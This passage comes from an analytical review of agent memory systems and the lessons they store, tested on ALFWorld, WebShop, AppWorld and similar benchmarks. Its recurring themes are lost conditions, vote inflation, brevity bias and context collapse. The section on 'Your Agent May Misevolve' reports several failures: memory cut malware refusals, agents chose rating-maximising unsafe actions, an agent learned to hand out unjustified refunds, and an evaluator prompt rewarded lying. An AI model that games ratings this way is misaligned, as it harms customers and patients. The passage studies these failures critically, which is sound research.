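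The missing part was probably obvious in the original episodes. In a task called "boil", the model did not need to record that the substance should get hotter. The model lost that information when it replaced "boil" with the broader category of state changes.

An entry from a run of ACE on ALFWorld has the opposite fault of being too narrow. For tasks that involve cooling a mug and putting it away, it tells the agent to search exposed surfaces for the exact mug, cool it once in the fridge, check that it is still in hand, and go straight to the "already-open cabinet". The entry can apply to at most 8 of the 48 evaluation tasks, because only those involve cooling anything. The details of the mug and the open cabinet reduce that number further.

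The entry still contains a sound general rule, which is to stop searching and checking once the object is cold. A capable agent could apply this rule to a cold potato and a countertop. Overspecified wording always wastes space, but how much it limits the entry's usefulness depends on how literally the agent reads it.

### A workflow with no stopping rule

The harm a lesson does is hard to judge by reading it, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues removed one lesson from a memory and ran the same tasks again. GPT-5.4-mini had built the memory by distilling 128 perfect WebShop purchases into eight workflows, in the style of Agent Workflow Memory.

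Workflow 8 was written for cases where the first page of search results has no plausible match. The agent should go to the next page and keep looking "until a suitable item appears". The workflow has no usable stopping condition because it doesn't define "suitable" or limit the number of pages. It also doesn't include trying a different search.

The researchers tested two agents on 50 shopping tasks, first with all eight workflows and then without Workflow 8. They ran each combination once. A win is a purchase that earns the full reward.

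| Agent | Memory | Wins of 50 | Mean reward | Page turns | Episodes with a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | All 8 workflows | 7 | 0.23 | 421 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Without Workflow 8 | 14 | 0.37 | 181 | 21 |
| GPT-5-mini | All 8 workflows | 18 | 0.49 | 559 | 28 |
| GPT-5-mini | Without Workflow 8 | 23 | 0.59 | 246 | 33 |

With single runs of 50 tasks, chance could account for some of the gain in wins. The change in behaviour is clearer. Without the workflow, both agents turned pages less than half as often, ran more searches and opened more products. Wins and episodes with a purchase both rose by seven for one agent and by five for the other. This fits the explanation that Workflow 8 had kept the agents from buying anything.

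Workflow 8 accounts for only part of the failures. Without it, GPT-5.4-mini still failed 36 of the 50 tasks and both agents turned many pages, so some of the paging was their default behavior.

Choosing only successful episodes did not prevent the workflow from losing its stopping condition. In each episode, the shopper had stopped paging and bought the right product, but the model that wrote the workflow recorded the paging and left out how the shopper knew when to stop.

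The memory as a whole looked useful even with Workflow 8 in it. In a separate comparison, the two agents earned mean rewards of 0.18 and 0.39 with no memory, and 0.23 and 0.49 with all eight workflows. Testing only the complete memory against the baseline would therefore have hidden the harm from Workflow 8. Testing lessons one at a time can expose such harm, but it requires at least one extra set of runs for each lesson.

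### Writing the conditions into the lesson

An obvious remedy is to have the model write down C as well as A. Many prompts for extracting lessons, including ExpeL's, instead encourage it to leave out C. *OntoAct* (2026) reproduces a prompt from WALL-E, another system that learns rules from experience. The prompt includes instructions to write rules "not tied to any specific item or tool" and to use only the features that influence the outcome of the action. These instructions conflict when the item causes the outcome, as with a rule about sparks in the microwave, which has to mention metal.

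CLIN, a learning agent (Majumder et al., 2023), uses a few fixed phrases to express uncertainty. In the version that Zhang, Lin and colleagues adapted for ScienceWorld, the model may write only that X "may be necessary", "should be necessary", "may contribute" or "does not contribute" to Y. These phrases keep the model from presenting every observation as a rule that always holds.

However, a graded phrase is less useful than a condition, because "may" indicates that a lesson holds in some tasks but not which ones. In the example with $g = 10$ and $h = 15$, an agent that always follows a lesson with $p = 0.5$ loses 2.5 points per task on average. If it knew the condition and followed the lesson only in the half of tasks where it holds, it would gain 5 points per task on average. The word "may" could lead the agent to ignore the lesson altogether, which would avoid the loss but give up the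 gain. The heating rule was in this format, and its "may be necessary" didn't exclude freezing.

Other systems record the circumstances separately. AutoGuide pairs each guideline with a description of the agent states where it applies. The prompt in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) has a similar "when_to_use" field for the type of task and a triggering condition. Its example of a good entry is "heat tasks where the target object is on a countertop". But the countertop may have nothing to do with why the advice worked, and the format alone doesn't require the model to check.

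In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether written preconditions improve an agent's performance. Their agent retrieved trajectories of successful ALFWorld chores, but the commands in them were in an older format. These trajectories lowered the success rate of Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, from 72.4% to 20.1%. They depended on the environment still accepting the old commands, a condition that was not written down. When a fixed program translated the commands, the success rate with full trajectories rose to 82.1%.

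The researchers then compared two shorter formats, both with translated commands. One listed only the actions, and the other also gave the situation before each action and its effect. The fuller format scored 81.3% against 79.1% with the 14B model, and 93.3% against 91.8% with the 72B model. These differences are well within what chance could produce. With the 14B model, for example, 15 tasks succeeded only with the fuller format and 12 only with the bare actions. The fuller format took up more than five times as much text.

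This is evidence against copying an action's surroundings into memory, but weaker evidence against recording conditions in general. As the "precondition", the program stored up to 320 characters of the last message the agent had received before acting. That message might describe everything on a shelf when only the mug mattered. Nobody had worked out which parts the action depended on.

### Testing whether a condition matters

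Some researchers test a lesson before trusting it. *RIMRULE* (2026) describes a system that compares a failed attempt with a correct one, identifies the reasoning error that caused the failure, and writes a short rule to prevent it. The system keeps the rule only if it has a clean "if–then" form and improves performance on the same query when added to the prompt.

The second requirement removes rules that don't work even where they came from. But it can't detect overgeneralization, because the query that produced a rule is a case where the rule ought to hold. The check therefore provides evidence about $g$ but not about $p$ or $h$. "Move food to a ceramic dish before heating it" would pass if the robot tried it again on the lasagne, and the robot would have to try it on the stove to reject it.

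*AhaBench* (2026) outlines a stricter test on tasks that weren't used to write the rule. The agent, its tools and the starting state stay the same, and only the text in its memory changes. The agent gets either the rule or text of the same length that is unrelated, shuffled or incorrect. If it scores no better with the rule than with the other texts, its score can't be attributed to the rule's content.

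The proposal also includes counterexamples, which come closest to testing for a lost condition. After seeing a case where an overgeneralized rule fails, the model has to correct the rule and keep the part that is still useful. For the kitchen robot, a good correction would add "in the microwave" to the rule about ceramic dishes. Deleting the whole rule would fix the problem with the soup, but the robot could then cause sparks in the microwave again.

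### What merging does to conditions

A correct condition can still disappear when the model later combines the lesson with others. Zhang, Lin and colleagues traced one lesson through a series of merges as GPT-5.4 worked on 200 puzzles. Each lesson had a "when to use" field and a list of steps. This one was for puzzles in which the solver keeps only the objects inside a rectangular frame. The original version also covered puzzles in which those objects must be mirrored. A later version replaced mirroring with recolouring, and the final version replaced recolouring with moving the objects by a fixed distance.

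The main condition survived every merge almost word for word, so explicit conditions can last, but the exceptions were lost. Losing them also made the rest of the lesson wrong, because the last version included an instruction to leave the objects in place if the examples did not show them moving, which is bad advice for a puzzle with mirrored objects.

Merging can also add false conditions. In another run, GPT-5.4 had to compress each new puzzle into a single entry. Its "when to use" text for frame puzzles came to include searching for objects of the same shape outside the frame, then changing one cell of the matching object inside. No family of puzzles in the experiment worked this way. The model had combined the frame rule with steps from two other families. The resulting lesson looks precise, and a reader would need the original episodes to discover that part of it was invented.

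On ScienceWorld, a condition disappeared from GPT-5.4-mini's memory and later returned. The researchers published the memory after 1, 10 and 20 rounds of consolidation over the same 485 episodes. The first version included advice to use a lighter or oven if the stove was broken, but the version from round 10 didn't mention a broken stove. The condition was back by round 20, presumably because the model had reread the episodes that had taught it. A system that had discarded those episodes could not have recovered the condition that way.

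One condition returned, but the memory's performance did not recover. Its average test score, which can be negative, fell from 7.45 after round 1 to −7.68 after round 10 and −8.66 after round 20. By then, all 17 entries began with "Some", as in "Some conductivity tasks" or "Some recipe tasks". Like CLIN's "may", this wording makes an entry harder to contradict but doesn't help the agent decide whether the entry applies to its current task.

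A condition kept in a lesson helps only if the agent checks it. In one run, GPT-5.4's memory after 250 puzzles contained two entries, both for puzzles in which the solver keeps the objects with the most common shape. The "when to use" text included this condition. The researchers then gave the agent a puzzle that required keeping the largest object. Without the memory, its program was correct on all ten test grids. With the memory, its program kept the most common shape and was correct on two. The agent followed the lesson even though the condition was in the prompt and the puzzle's examples contradicted it.

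## Why harmful lessons keep high scores

Most memory systems decide which lessons to keep by scoring them, for example by votes from a language model or by the success of the episode that produced the lesson. These scores provide some information, but none directly measures whether a lesson is true or whether the agent would do better without it, so a harmful lesson can rank first and stay there.

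### What each score measures

| Score | What raises it | How a bad lesson can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in ExpeL | A model endorses or edits the lesson | The lesson is so general that no episode contradicts it |
| Support in IBM's system | A model derives an equivalent lesson from another episode | Many episodes lead to the same mistaken assumption |
| Helpful count in ACE | A model credits the lesson after an attempt | The attempt succeeded for other reasons |
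| Success of the source episode in Agent Workflow Memory | An evaluator accepts the outcome | The evaluator is wrong, or it rewards the wrong behaviour |

What a designer would like to know is the difference the lesson makes:

$$\Delta = P(\text{success} \mid \text{lesson}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no lesson})$$

A record of how often the agent succeeded with the lesson in its prompt covers only the first term. Suppose an agent would complete 80 of 100 tasks without a certain lesson but completes only 75 with it. If the system adds a point after every success and subtracts one after every failure, this harmful lesson still ends with a score of 75 − 25 = +50. Only a run without the lesson would reveal the harm. Researchers discovered the effect of Workflow 8 this way, by removing it from the shopping agent's memory.

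The counters in ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues) use more than the task's outcome. As the Generator works, it notes which bullets it found useful or misleading, and these notes go to the Reflector. They can expose a bullet that led to a visible error, but are less likely to expose one that kept the agent from trying a better approach, because the trajectory doesn't include that approach. The counts also don't show when the agent accumulated them, so they may not reflect a later change in its tools.

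### The ExpeL lesson with 99 votes

Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran ExpeL on ALFWorld for much longer than its original training stage. GPT-5-nano, a small model, managed the list of lessons through 200 rounds of updates, using 64 trajectories for each of the six types of chore. The list then contained nine lessons, and the top one had 99 votes. The researchers published its text at three points, paraphrased here:

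| Round | Votes | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | If the task is to examine one object with another, find both and try the direct command, such as using the second object, before moving anything |
| 80 | 46 | Choose the simplest action that advances the current subgoal, with few prerequisites and little movement |
| 200 | 99 | Choose actions that advance the current subgoal, use the nearest feasible item, check prerequisites, and interleave subgoals when beneficial |

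The first version addresses a specific difficulty. Some ALFWorld chores require the agent to look at an object by the light of a desk lamp, and it can waste many steps carrying things around before it tries the right command. The last version is close to a truism, because an agent pursuing a subgoal already prefers actions that advance it. It also gives no way to tell which item is "feasible" or when interleaving is "beneficial".

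Each edit kept the old votes and added another. Zhang, Lin and colleagues estimate that about 80 of the 99 votes went to earlier wordings. The three snapshots alone show that at least 46 did, because the count had already reached 46 when the text was still different.

Resetting the count after each edit would correct the bookkeeping, but vague advice might still collect more votes than specific advice. The lesson gained 18 votes in the first 80 rounds and 53 in the next 120, about twice as many per round. This may be because general advice fits every trajectory, whereas the original rule was relevant to only one of six types of chore. Or GPT-5-nano may simply have edited the lesson more often in the later rounds. Three counts from one run are too few to tell which explanation is right.

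General advice is also hard to vote off the list because it doesn't contradict anything. A lesson near the bottom of the same list, with two votes, advised the agent to prefer reversible actions and consider alternative plans. It was about as generic as the lesson with 99 votes, so the ranking did not separate specific advice from generic advice.

In this example, the truism does harm mainly because it replaced the rule about examining objects, which could have helped the agent with the lamp chores. Following the truism would rarely lead to a wrong action. Its high vote count makes it look like the most valuable lesson in the store.

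### A rule supported by many episodes

Scoring lessons by support instead of votes does not rule out harmful ones. Jayaram and colleagues expected that they could trust a lesson that many episodes had produced independently, but one of their high-support lessons on AppWorld caused the agent to fail a task that it had completed without memory.

The lesson was about pagination. AppWorld applications return long lists, such as a user's songs, in pages, and an agent has to request pages until it has them all. The lesson's instruction was to "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned". This is correct if the agent has the correct page limit, because a page that isn't full must be the last one.

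The agent didn't know the limit. It assumed 20 items per page, but the application's default was 5. If the list had 12 items, for example, the following would happen:

1. The agent requests the first page without specifying a limit.
2. The application returns 5 items, which is a full page by its own default.
3. The agent compares 5 with 20 and concludes that this was the last page.
4. It continues the task with 5 items and never sees the other 7.

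No error message appears. The agent has a valid list and has followed its lesson exactly, so nothing in the trajectory shows that items are missing unless someone checks the final result.

The IBM team corrected the lesson by hand to "pass an explicit page limit and loop until a page comes back empty". With the same list of 12 items and an explicit limit of 20, the agent receives all 12 on the first page, gets an empty second page, and stops. The corrected lesson requires one additional request but no longer depends on a guess about the default limit.

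After the correction, the agent again completed the task it had been failing, and task-goal completion on the hardest AppWorld tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. The recovered task is good evidence that the correction helped, because the team could trace the error step by step. The wider gain is less certain. The percentages fit a hard tier of 63 tasks, so the increase is about four tasks, just under the five or so that the team treats as noise. The team also saw related tasks switch between success and failure after unrelated prompt edits, so some of the four might have changed with any rewording.

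Support failed here because repeated derivations are not necessarily independent. Suppose the chance that a derived lesson contains a certain mistake is 20%. If five episodes led to the lesson independently, the chance that all five contained the mistake would be

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about 0.03%. If all five rest on one shared assumption that has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance is still 20%. In IBM's study, the same model carried out the tasks, wrote the lessons and merged them, so its habits could affect every derivation. A model that doesn't think to check the page limit can leave it out of five lessons as easily as one.

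Counting errors can also raise a lesson's support. In an early version of IBM's system, if the merging model listed the same lesson twice in one merge, the program counted it twice. An automated code reviewer caught the bug, and the team now checks that the support of all merged lessons adds up to the number of original lessons. This check makes the count accurate, but support still only measures how often a lesson occurred.

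The count also affects which lessons the agent reads. IBM's selective mode always includes high-support lessons, so a mistaken lesson that came from many episodes will reach more tasks than one from a single episode.

Jayaram and colleagues did not automate a repair. Their system cannot mark a lesson as contradicted, outdated or harmful, and they now think the most important thing it lacks is a signal of correctness or recency. They would not run a memory loop unsupervised without one. Only a correctness signal would have caught the pagination rule. Preferring recent lessons helps when circumstances change, but the default page size had not changed, and a newer lesson could have contained the same assumption.

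### Missing and mistaken feedback

A score based on outcomes is only as reliable as the information the system has about those outcomes. The financial tests of ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet show how much this can matter. FiNER is a labelling task with 139 possible labels, while Formula requires the model to apply financial concepts and calculate a result. In these runs, the systems updated their memory as they worked through the test questions. The table gives accuracy in percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, as reported by Zhang, Hu and colleagues.

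| System | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, correct answers available | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, no correct answers | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE, correct answers available | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE, no correct answers | 67.3 | 78.5 |

Both systems improved on the model alone in both tests when given the correct answers, but without those answers, only ACE improved, and only on Formula. The researchers attribute the difference to misleading signals, which can pollute the memory when a system cannot reliably tell whether it succeeded.

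ACE is an exception on Formula, where it scored two points higher without the answers than with them. A calculation may be easier for a model to check by itself than a choice among 139 labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dynamic Cheatsheet lost five points on the same questions. ACE's separate Reflector may have helped, though these results don't isolate its effect.

On AppWorld, where ACE can learn from whether the agent's code ran, training without the correct solutions lowered its average score only from 59.4 to 57.2. But code can run without an error and still add up the wrong payments, a mistake that only a check of the total would reveal.

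Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested ACE with noisy or harmful reflections. They report that performance declined gradually and stayed above the model alone unless every update was adversarial. This suggests that ACE can tolerate occasional bad lessons, but it is hard to reconcile with the FiNER result, where ACE fell below the model alone without any adversary. One possible explanation is that good lessons can compensate for occasional errors, but a model that misunderstands a label may repeat the same error in every lesson about it.

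An agent can also draw a bad lesson from a correct verdict. Zhang, Lin and colleagues later compared ACE with and without correct labels across several models. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | ACE with labels | ACE without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 76 | 65 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5-mini | 14 | 10 | 13 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 57 | 52 |
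| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 60 | 74 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 85 | 79 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52 | 56 | 60 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 83 | 73 |

Labels raised the score in four of the seven rows and lowered it in three. The differences of three to six points could easily be noise, but the larger ones also include both gains and losses. With labels, Qwen gained 11 points on AppWorld and Claude Haiku lost 14. The Reflector can use the right answer to detect that an attempt failed, but it still has to identify the cause and write advice that will apply to another task.

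The same researchers saw a much larger failure on WebShop. When GPT-5-mini used a playbook that ACE had built without labels, its average reward was close to 0 out of 100, compared with 39 without memory. They stopped testing ACE on WebShop before trying it with labels, so it is unknown whether better feedback would have prevented the failure.

Feedback can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent's decisions. During IBM's tests, one model's provider rejected a setting in the team's requests and returned an error. The test program ignored the error, so every task failed, but the log still looked plausible. A system that learned from those failures would have written lessons about mistakes the agent never made.

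Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output. If that output was wrong, the agent can repeat the mistake and then store the new attempt as another example. They also found that some apparently correct episodes are poor guides to later tasks. They propose judging a stored episode by how well the agent does on later tasks that use it. This comes closer to measuring usefulness than judging the original episode does, but without a no-memory comparison it still leaves out the second term of $\Delta$.

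### Success that rewards unsafe behaviour

In the cases so far, the system misjudged whether a lesson helped with the task. A lesson can also help the agent earn a high score by doing something it should not do. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two kinds of memory.

The first experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past work into a memory. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and learned from 50 ordinary software repairs over three rounds. It then received 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware. It refused 99.4% of them without the memory but only 54.4% with it, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. GPT-4o graded the responses.

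The software repairs were not malicious, so the agent had not learned to write malware from its memory. Shao and colleagues suggest that it relied too heavily on past experience without considering the new situation. The agent may also have recorded how to complete coding tasks without recording that some requests should be refused, because every repair request during training was legitimate.

The prompt without memory, however, contained only a one-sentence instruction to be a helpful coding assistant, while the prompt with memory also told the agent to use strategies from earlier successful tasks to complete the current one. Some of the drop in refusals may therefore have come from this added instruction or the longer prompt. A control with the same instruction but unrelated text in place of the strategies would separate these effects from the effect of the strategies.

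#### Choosing what earned high ratings

The second experiment was about reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. It used the memory format of AgentNet, a system that stores successful and failed episodes and retrieves them for new tasks.

In the static test, the researchers created 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and wrote the memory for each by hand. Each memory contained three successes and three failures. The customer service prompt also listed how often each action had succeeded, and defined success as a customer satisfaction score of at least 90. Seven models then responded to a new request, and both Gemini 2.5 Pro and a human judged whether the response was safe.

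In one medical case, the user had been shot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as the medical agent, reassured the user and suggested deep breathing, the kind of response that had high ratings in its memory. Reassurance may well satisfy an anxious patient, but someone with a gunshot wound needs emergency care. The past ratings measured how patients felt about the response, not whether it would be medically adequate for a new patient.

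Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of the 40 cases. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Without memory, the rate was zero for every model.

These figures show that a misleading history can change what capable models do, but they aren't an estimate of how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers designed the cases to contain misleading histories. The zero for agents without memory may be partly due to the question given to the judge. Under the published prompt, the judge was to decide whether memory of earlier interactions had affected the assistant and led it to make an inappropriate decision. If the researchers used the same prompt for agents without memory, the judge could hardly answer yes, even if a response was poor.

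#### A refund that changed later decisions

In the dynamic test, the agent built up its own memory. One copy of Qwen2.5-72B played customers with problems or questions, and another played the service agent. After each exchange, an evaluator gave a rating and written feedback, which went into the service agent's memory. The researchers ran 100 rounds and gave the agent ten test requests after every ten.

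The unsafe rate was stable at first, then rose sharply at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, according to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Afterwards it associated refunds with high ratings and offered them more readily, even when the request didn't justify one. The interaction had been a success for the customer, so nothing in the rating indicated to the agent that the refund was a mistake.

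With ten test requests at each point, one changed answer moves the rate by ten percentage points, so the exact shape of the rise is uncertain. The logged refund is a plausible cause, but confirming it would require removing that episode and repeating the later rounds.

How the evaluator assigns ratings also matters. The appendix includes a prompt for rating a sales conversation about a drone that isn't waterproof. It instructs the evaluator to give a high score only if the seller lies about what the drone can do, and a low score if the seller admits the limitation or recommends another model. An agent that learns from those ratings is rewarded for lying. If the refund test used a similarly slanted evaluator, its results would show what happens under a bad rating system and be weaker evidence about ordinary customers, who may value an honest answer.

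#### Attempts to reduce the harm

Shao and colleagues tried adding an instruction that memories were "for reference only" and that the agent had to decide independently based on the current context. It helped in both experiments:

| Measure | Memory alone | Memory with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests refused | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful attacks | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe responses in the reward-hacking cases, average | 71.8% | 51.4% |

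The agent was still far less safe than it had been without memory. The instruction to question past experience doesn't identify which memories are misleading. It applies equally to sound lessons, so an agent that follows it closely could lose some of their benefit.

A 2026 result on ordinary task performance supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used GEPA, a program that automatically improves prompts, to help an agent whose memory had made it less accurate. GEPA recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and it did so by instructing the agent to distrust the memory.

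As a more direct safeguard, Shao and colleagues recommend running a set of safety tests on each new version of the memory before the agent uses it, and keeping earlier versions that passed so that operators can restore one if a new version fails. The ten test requests at round 60 of the dynamic experiment were the main part of such a check. They revealed the change in the agent's behaviour, and an operator could have restored the memory from round 50, before the rewarded refund. The customer ratings would not have prompted anyone to do so, because a high rating had taught the agent to give refunds.

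## Brevity bias and context collapse

When a language model shortens a text, it can drop lessons that are correct and well supported. Brevity bias removes such lessons over many optimization steps, whereas context collapse removes most of a memory in a single rewrite.

Brevity bias and context collapse can both leave a document with little of its original text. A document that lost 5% of its text in each of 60 rewrites would keep only $0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$ of its original length, although no single rewrite would look alarming. Brevity bias may also not change the length, if the text starts short and the optimizer never adds detail.

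### Near-identical prompts for software tests

The usual example of brevity bias comes from software testing. In *The Prompt Alchemist* (2025), Gao and colleagues studied prompts that ask a language model to write test cases for a program. They measured line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. On Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java projects, ChatGPT's tests covered 24.46% of lines with the best prompt they compared and 21.92% with the worst.

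Prompt optimizers are programs that search for better wording by having a language model write variations on a prompt, testing them, and building on the ones that score best. Gao and colleagues warn that this search can converge too early on a local optimum, a prompt that no small change improves even though a very different prompt would be better.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues cite this work as evidence of brevity bias. By their account, the optimizers kept producing nearly identical instructions, such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected." That instruction fits any program and doesn't indicate which inputs might expose a bug. The optimized prompts also tended to keep the faults of the prompts they started from, so the same errors recurred round after round.

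This is stronger evidence that the prompts were similar than that brevity was harmful. Wording changed coverage by about 2.5 percentage points, but the figures don't isolate the effect of length. The prompts were also all for one kind of task, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues extended the argument to agents that need many separate lessons.

One reason an optimizer might drop specific advice is that it compares prompts on a small set of tasks. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the optimizer GEPA on AppWorld, it checked candidate prompts on 57 tasks. Suppose a rule matters in one task out of 100. The chance that 57 randomly chosen tasks include none that needs the rule is

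$$0.99^{57} \approx 0.56$$

Most of the time, then, the prompt would score just as well without the rule. In those cases, any preference for shorter text, whether from the optimizer's instructions or the model's tendencies, would be enough to remove it.

### The case for short prompts

*GEPA* (2025) provides the main counterevidence. In GEPA, a language model reads a few trajectories, describes what went wrong, and proposes a new prompt. GEPA then tests the proposal and keeps a varied set of strong prompts, whose lessons it can combine later. GEPA outperformed MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimizer at the time, by 12% in accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. It also scored higher than GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the model's weights, even though GRPO used 24,000 attempts.

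GEPA's developers consider brevity a strength, according to Zhang, Hu and colleagues. Shorter instructions cost less to run because the agent rereads them at every step. On AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 read about 169,000 input tokens per task with GEPA's prompt, 172,000 with the ordinary prompt, and 366,000 with an ACE playbook. GEPA therefore improved the prompt without adding to the running cost, while the playbook more than doubled the number of input tokens. Caching, however, reduces the price of rereading them.

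The benefit of the longer text depended heavily on the task. The table gives scores for DeepSeek-V3.1 after both methods had learned from training examples:

| Benchmark | Model alone | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, average of completion measures | 42.4 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| DDXPlus, medical diagnosis | 75.2 | 76.4 | 90.2 |
| BIRD-SQL, simple database queries | 46.4 | 51.6 | 53.5 |
| BIRD-SQL, moderate queries | 48.2 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
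| BIRD-SQL, challenging queries | 55.1 | 57.2 | 56.6 |

ACE did far better on AppWorld and in medicine, where an agent can use many separate facts about apps or diseases. GEPA's single prompt did slightly better on the harder database queries. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who ran these comparisons, also acknowledge that HotpotQA questions often benefit more from concise instructions, and that the Game of 24 may need only one reusable rule.

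It is also unclear that brevity explains GEPA's low score on AppWorld. The prompt GEPA produced there contains advice for six kinds of task, such as splitting bills and changing alarms, and part of it is overspecified rather than generic. For example, files from March should go in a folder called Rome and files from April in one called Santorini, and payment requests should include the words "I paid for cable bill." An agent that followed this advice on another task could move files to the wrong folder.

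### A collapse on AppWorld

The best-known case of context collapse comes from a run of Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, in which the model wrote out its whole memory again after each task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues recorded the size of the memory and the agent's accuracy:

| Point in the run | Tokens in memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7 |
| Step 61 | 122 | 57.1 |
| Agent without memory | 0 | 63.7 |

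The rewrite removed more than 99% of the text in one step. The percentages are consistent with AppWorld's standard set of 168 test tasks, where they would equal 112, 96 and 107 successes. If so, the agent solved 16 fewer tasks after the rewrite, a drop well beyond ordinary variation between runs.

However, the agent had solved only about five more tasks with the large document than with no memory. Losing the document's lessons could explain a fall back to the baseline, but not a further drop of 11 tasks. The remaining text may have contained bad advice. The prompt may also have contributed, since the Dynamic Cheatsheet agent, unlike the agent without memory, had long instructions to search its cheatsheet for patterns and follow a set procedure. Running the same prompt with an empty cheatsheet would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the remaining text.

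This is a single run, so it shows that a collapse can happen but not how often. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that any system is at risk if a model has to rewrite everything the system has accumulated, because the model tends to compress a long text when it reproduces it. Dynamic Cheatsheet's developers had earlier seen the model replace old tips with a remark that it had kept them, which supports this argument.

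### Fifty household lessons merged into one

Zhang, Lin and colleagues documented a second collapse, on ALFWorld, and published what remained of the memory. GPT-5-nano maintained a memory of up to 50 lessons. At each stage, it received six new trajectories from one type of chore and rewrote the memory. After stage 168, the memory held 50 lessons totaling 48,506 characters. After stage 169, it held one lesson of 1,960 characters, about 4% of the earlier length.

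Three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model then attempted the same 48 chores with each version of the memory:

| Model | Wins without memory | Wins with 50 lessons | Wins with one lesson | Change after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15 | 35 | 29 | −6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15 | 36 | 26 | −10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19 | 37 | 24 | −13 |

Unlike on AppWorld, every model still did better with the collapsed memory than with none. The only lesson left is a ten-step routine for all chores. It probably remained useful because it still specifies the fridge for cooling, the microwave for heating and the sink for cleaning, and lists a few mistakes to avoid, such as forgetting to take out the heated object.

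What it mostly lost was the relation between one piece of advice and another. Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify three distinctions that had been lessons of their own:

| Distinction among the 50 lessons | What the merged lesson contains |
|---|---|
| Cooling and cleaning work differently from heating | All three in one clause, as if they were equivalent |
| When to carry two objects together and when to move them one at a time | A fixed sequence for moving both, followed by "carry both if inventory permits" |
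| For chores that involve examining something by lamplight, the object and the lamp must be in the same place | The ninth step of a routine that is mainly about moving objects |

Knowing how cooling differs from heating saves steps. An agent holding a mug can usually cool it with a single command at the fridge, without putting it inside first. The merged lesson still contains that command but no longer presents it as a shortcut, so the agent has to work out which steps of a general routine its current chore needs.

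The largest model lost the most wins. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models get more out of a detailed memory and so lose more when the details are removed. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. Before the merge, the memory had added 20 wins for the smallest model, 21 for the middle one and 18 for the largest, so the largest had not gained more. With 48 chores and one run per result, chance could explain the smallest model's drop of six wins, but it probably doesn't explain the largest model's drop of 13.

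The next stage began to rebuild the memory, which then held two lessons and 3,410 characters. But GPT-5-nano had only the merged lesson and six new trajectories to work from, so it could not restore the exact wording of the other lessons.

### Twelve rules or 191 lessons

In both collapses, the model shortened the memory without being told to. Jayaram and colleagues at IBM asked for a short memory and could measure the resulting loss in performance. Their first consolidation prompt requested a small set of highly relevant rules, and the model reduced the 290 original lessons to 12. They say that the rules "read well." They later replaced this step with the more cautious merging that left 191 lessons, and compared the results on AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.2. The last column of the table converts the percentages into numbers of tasks.

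| Memory | Task-goal completion | Gain | Tasks completed of 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | – | 134 |
| Summary of 12 rules | 82.7 | 2.9 | 139 |
| The 47 lessons with a support of two or more | 85.7 | 5.9 | 144 |
| All 191 lessons | 89.3 | 9.5 | 150 |

The agent completed 11 more tasks with the full set than with the summary. Scenario-goal completion, the stricter measure, rose 16.1 points with the full set, more than twice the gain with the summary. Jayaram and colleagues consider this outside support for both brevity bias and context collapse. The result is good evidence that a short summary can leave out useful lessons, but it doesn't show that models drift toward short summaries on their own, because the prompt asked for one.

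They attribute the 11-task difference to the 144 one-off lessons, those with a support of one. The row for the 47 recurring lessons provides a check. Adding the one-off lessons to those 47 raised the total by six tasks, just above the noise. The other five tasks are the difference between the 47 recurring lessons and the 12-rule summary. The one-off lessons therefore account for roughly half of what the summary lost, and the rest of the loss probably came from detail that the summary removed from more common lessons.

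A lesson that came up once can look unimportant to a model writing a summary, but many rare lessons together can matter in most tasks. Suppose that each of the 144 is relevant to one task in 147, since each came from one of 147 practice episodes. An average new task would then call for

$$144 \times \frac{1}{147} \approx 1$$

of them. The real frequencies are unknown, and some of these lessons may be too specific to help again. Still, the estimate shows how a summary could drop 144 lessons that each seem negligible and leave the agent without help on most tasks.

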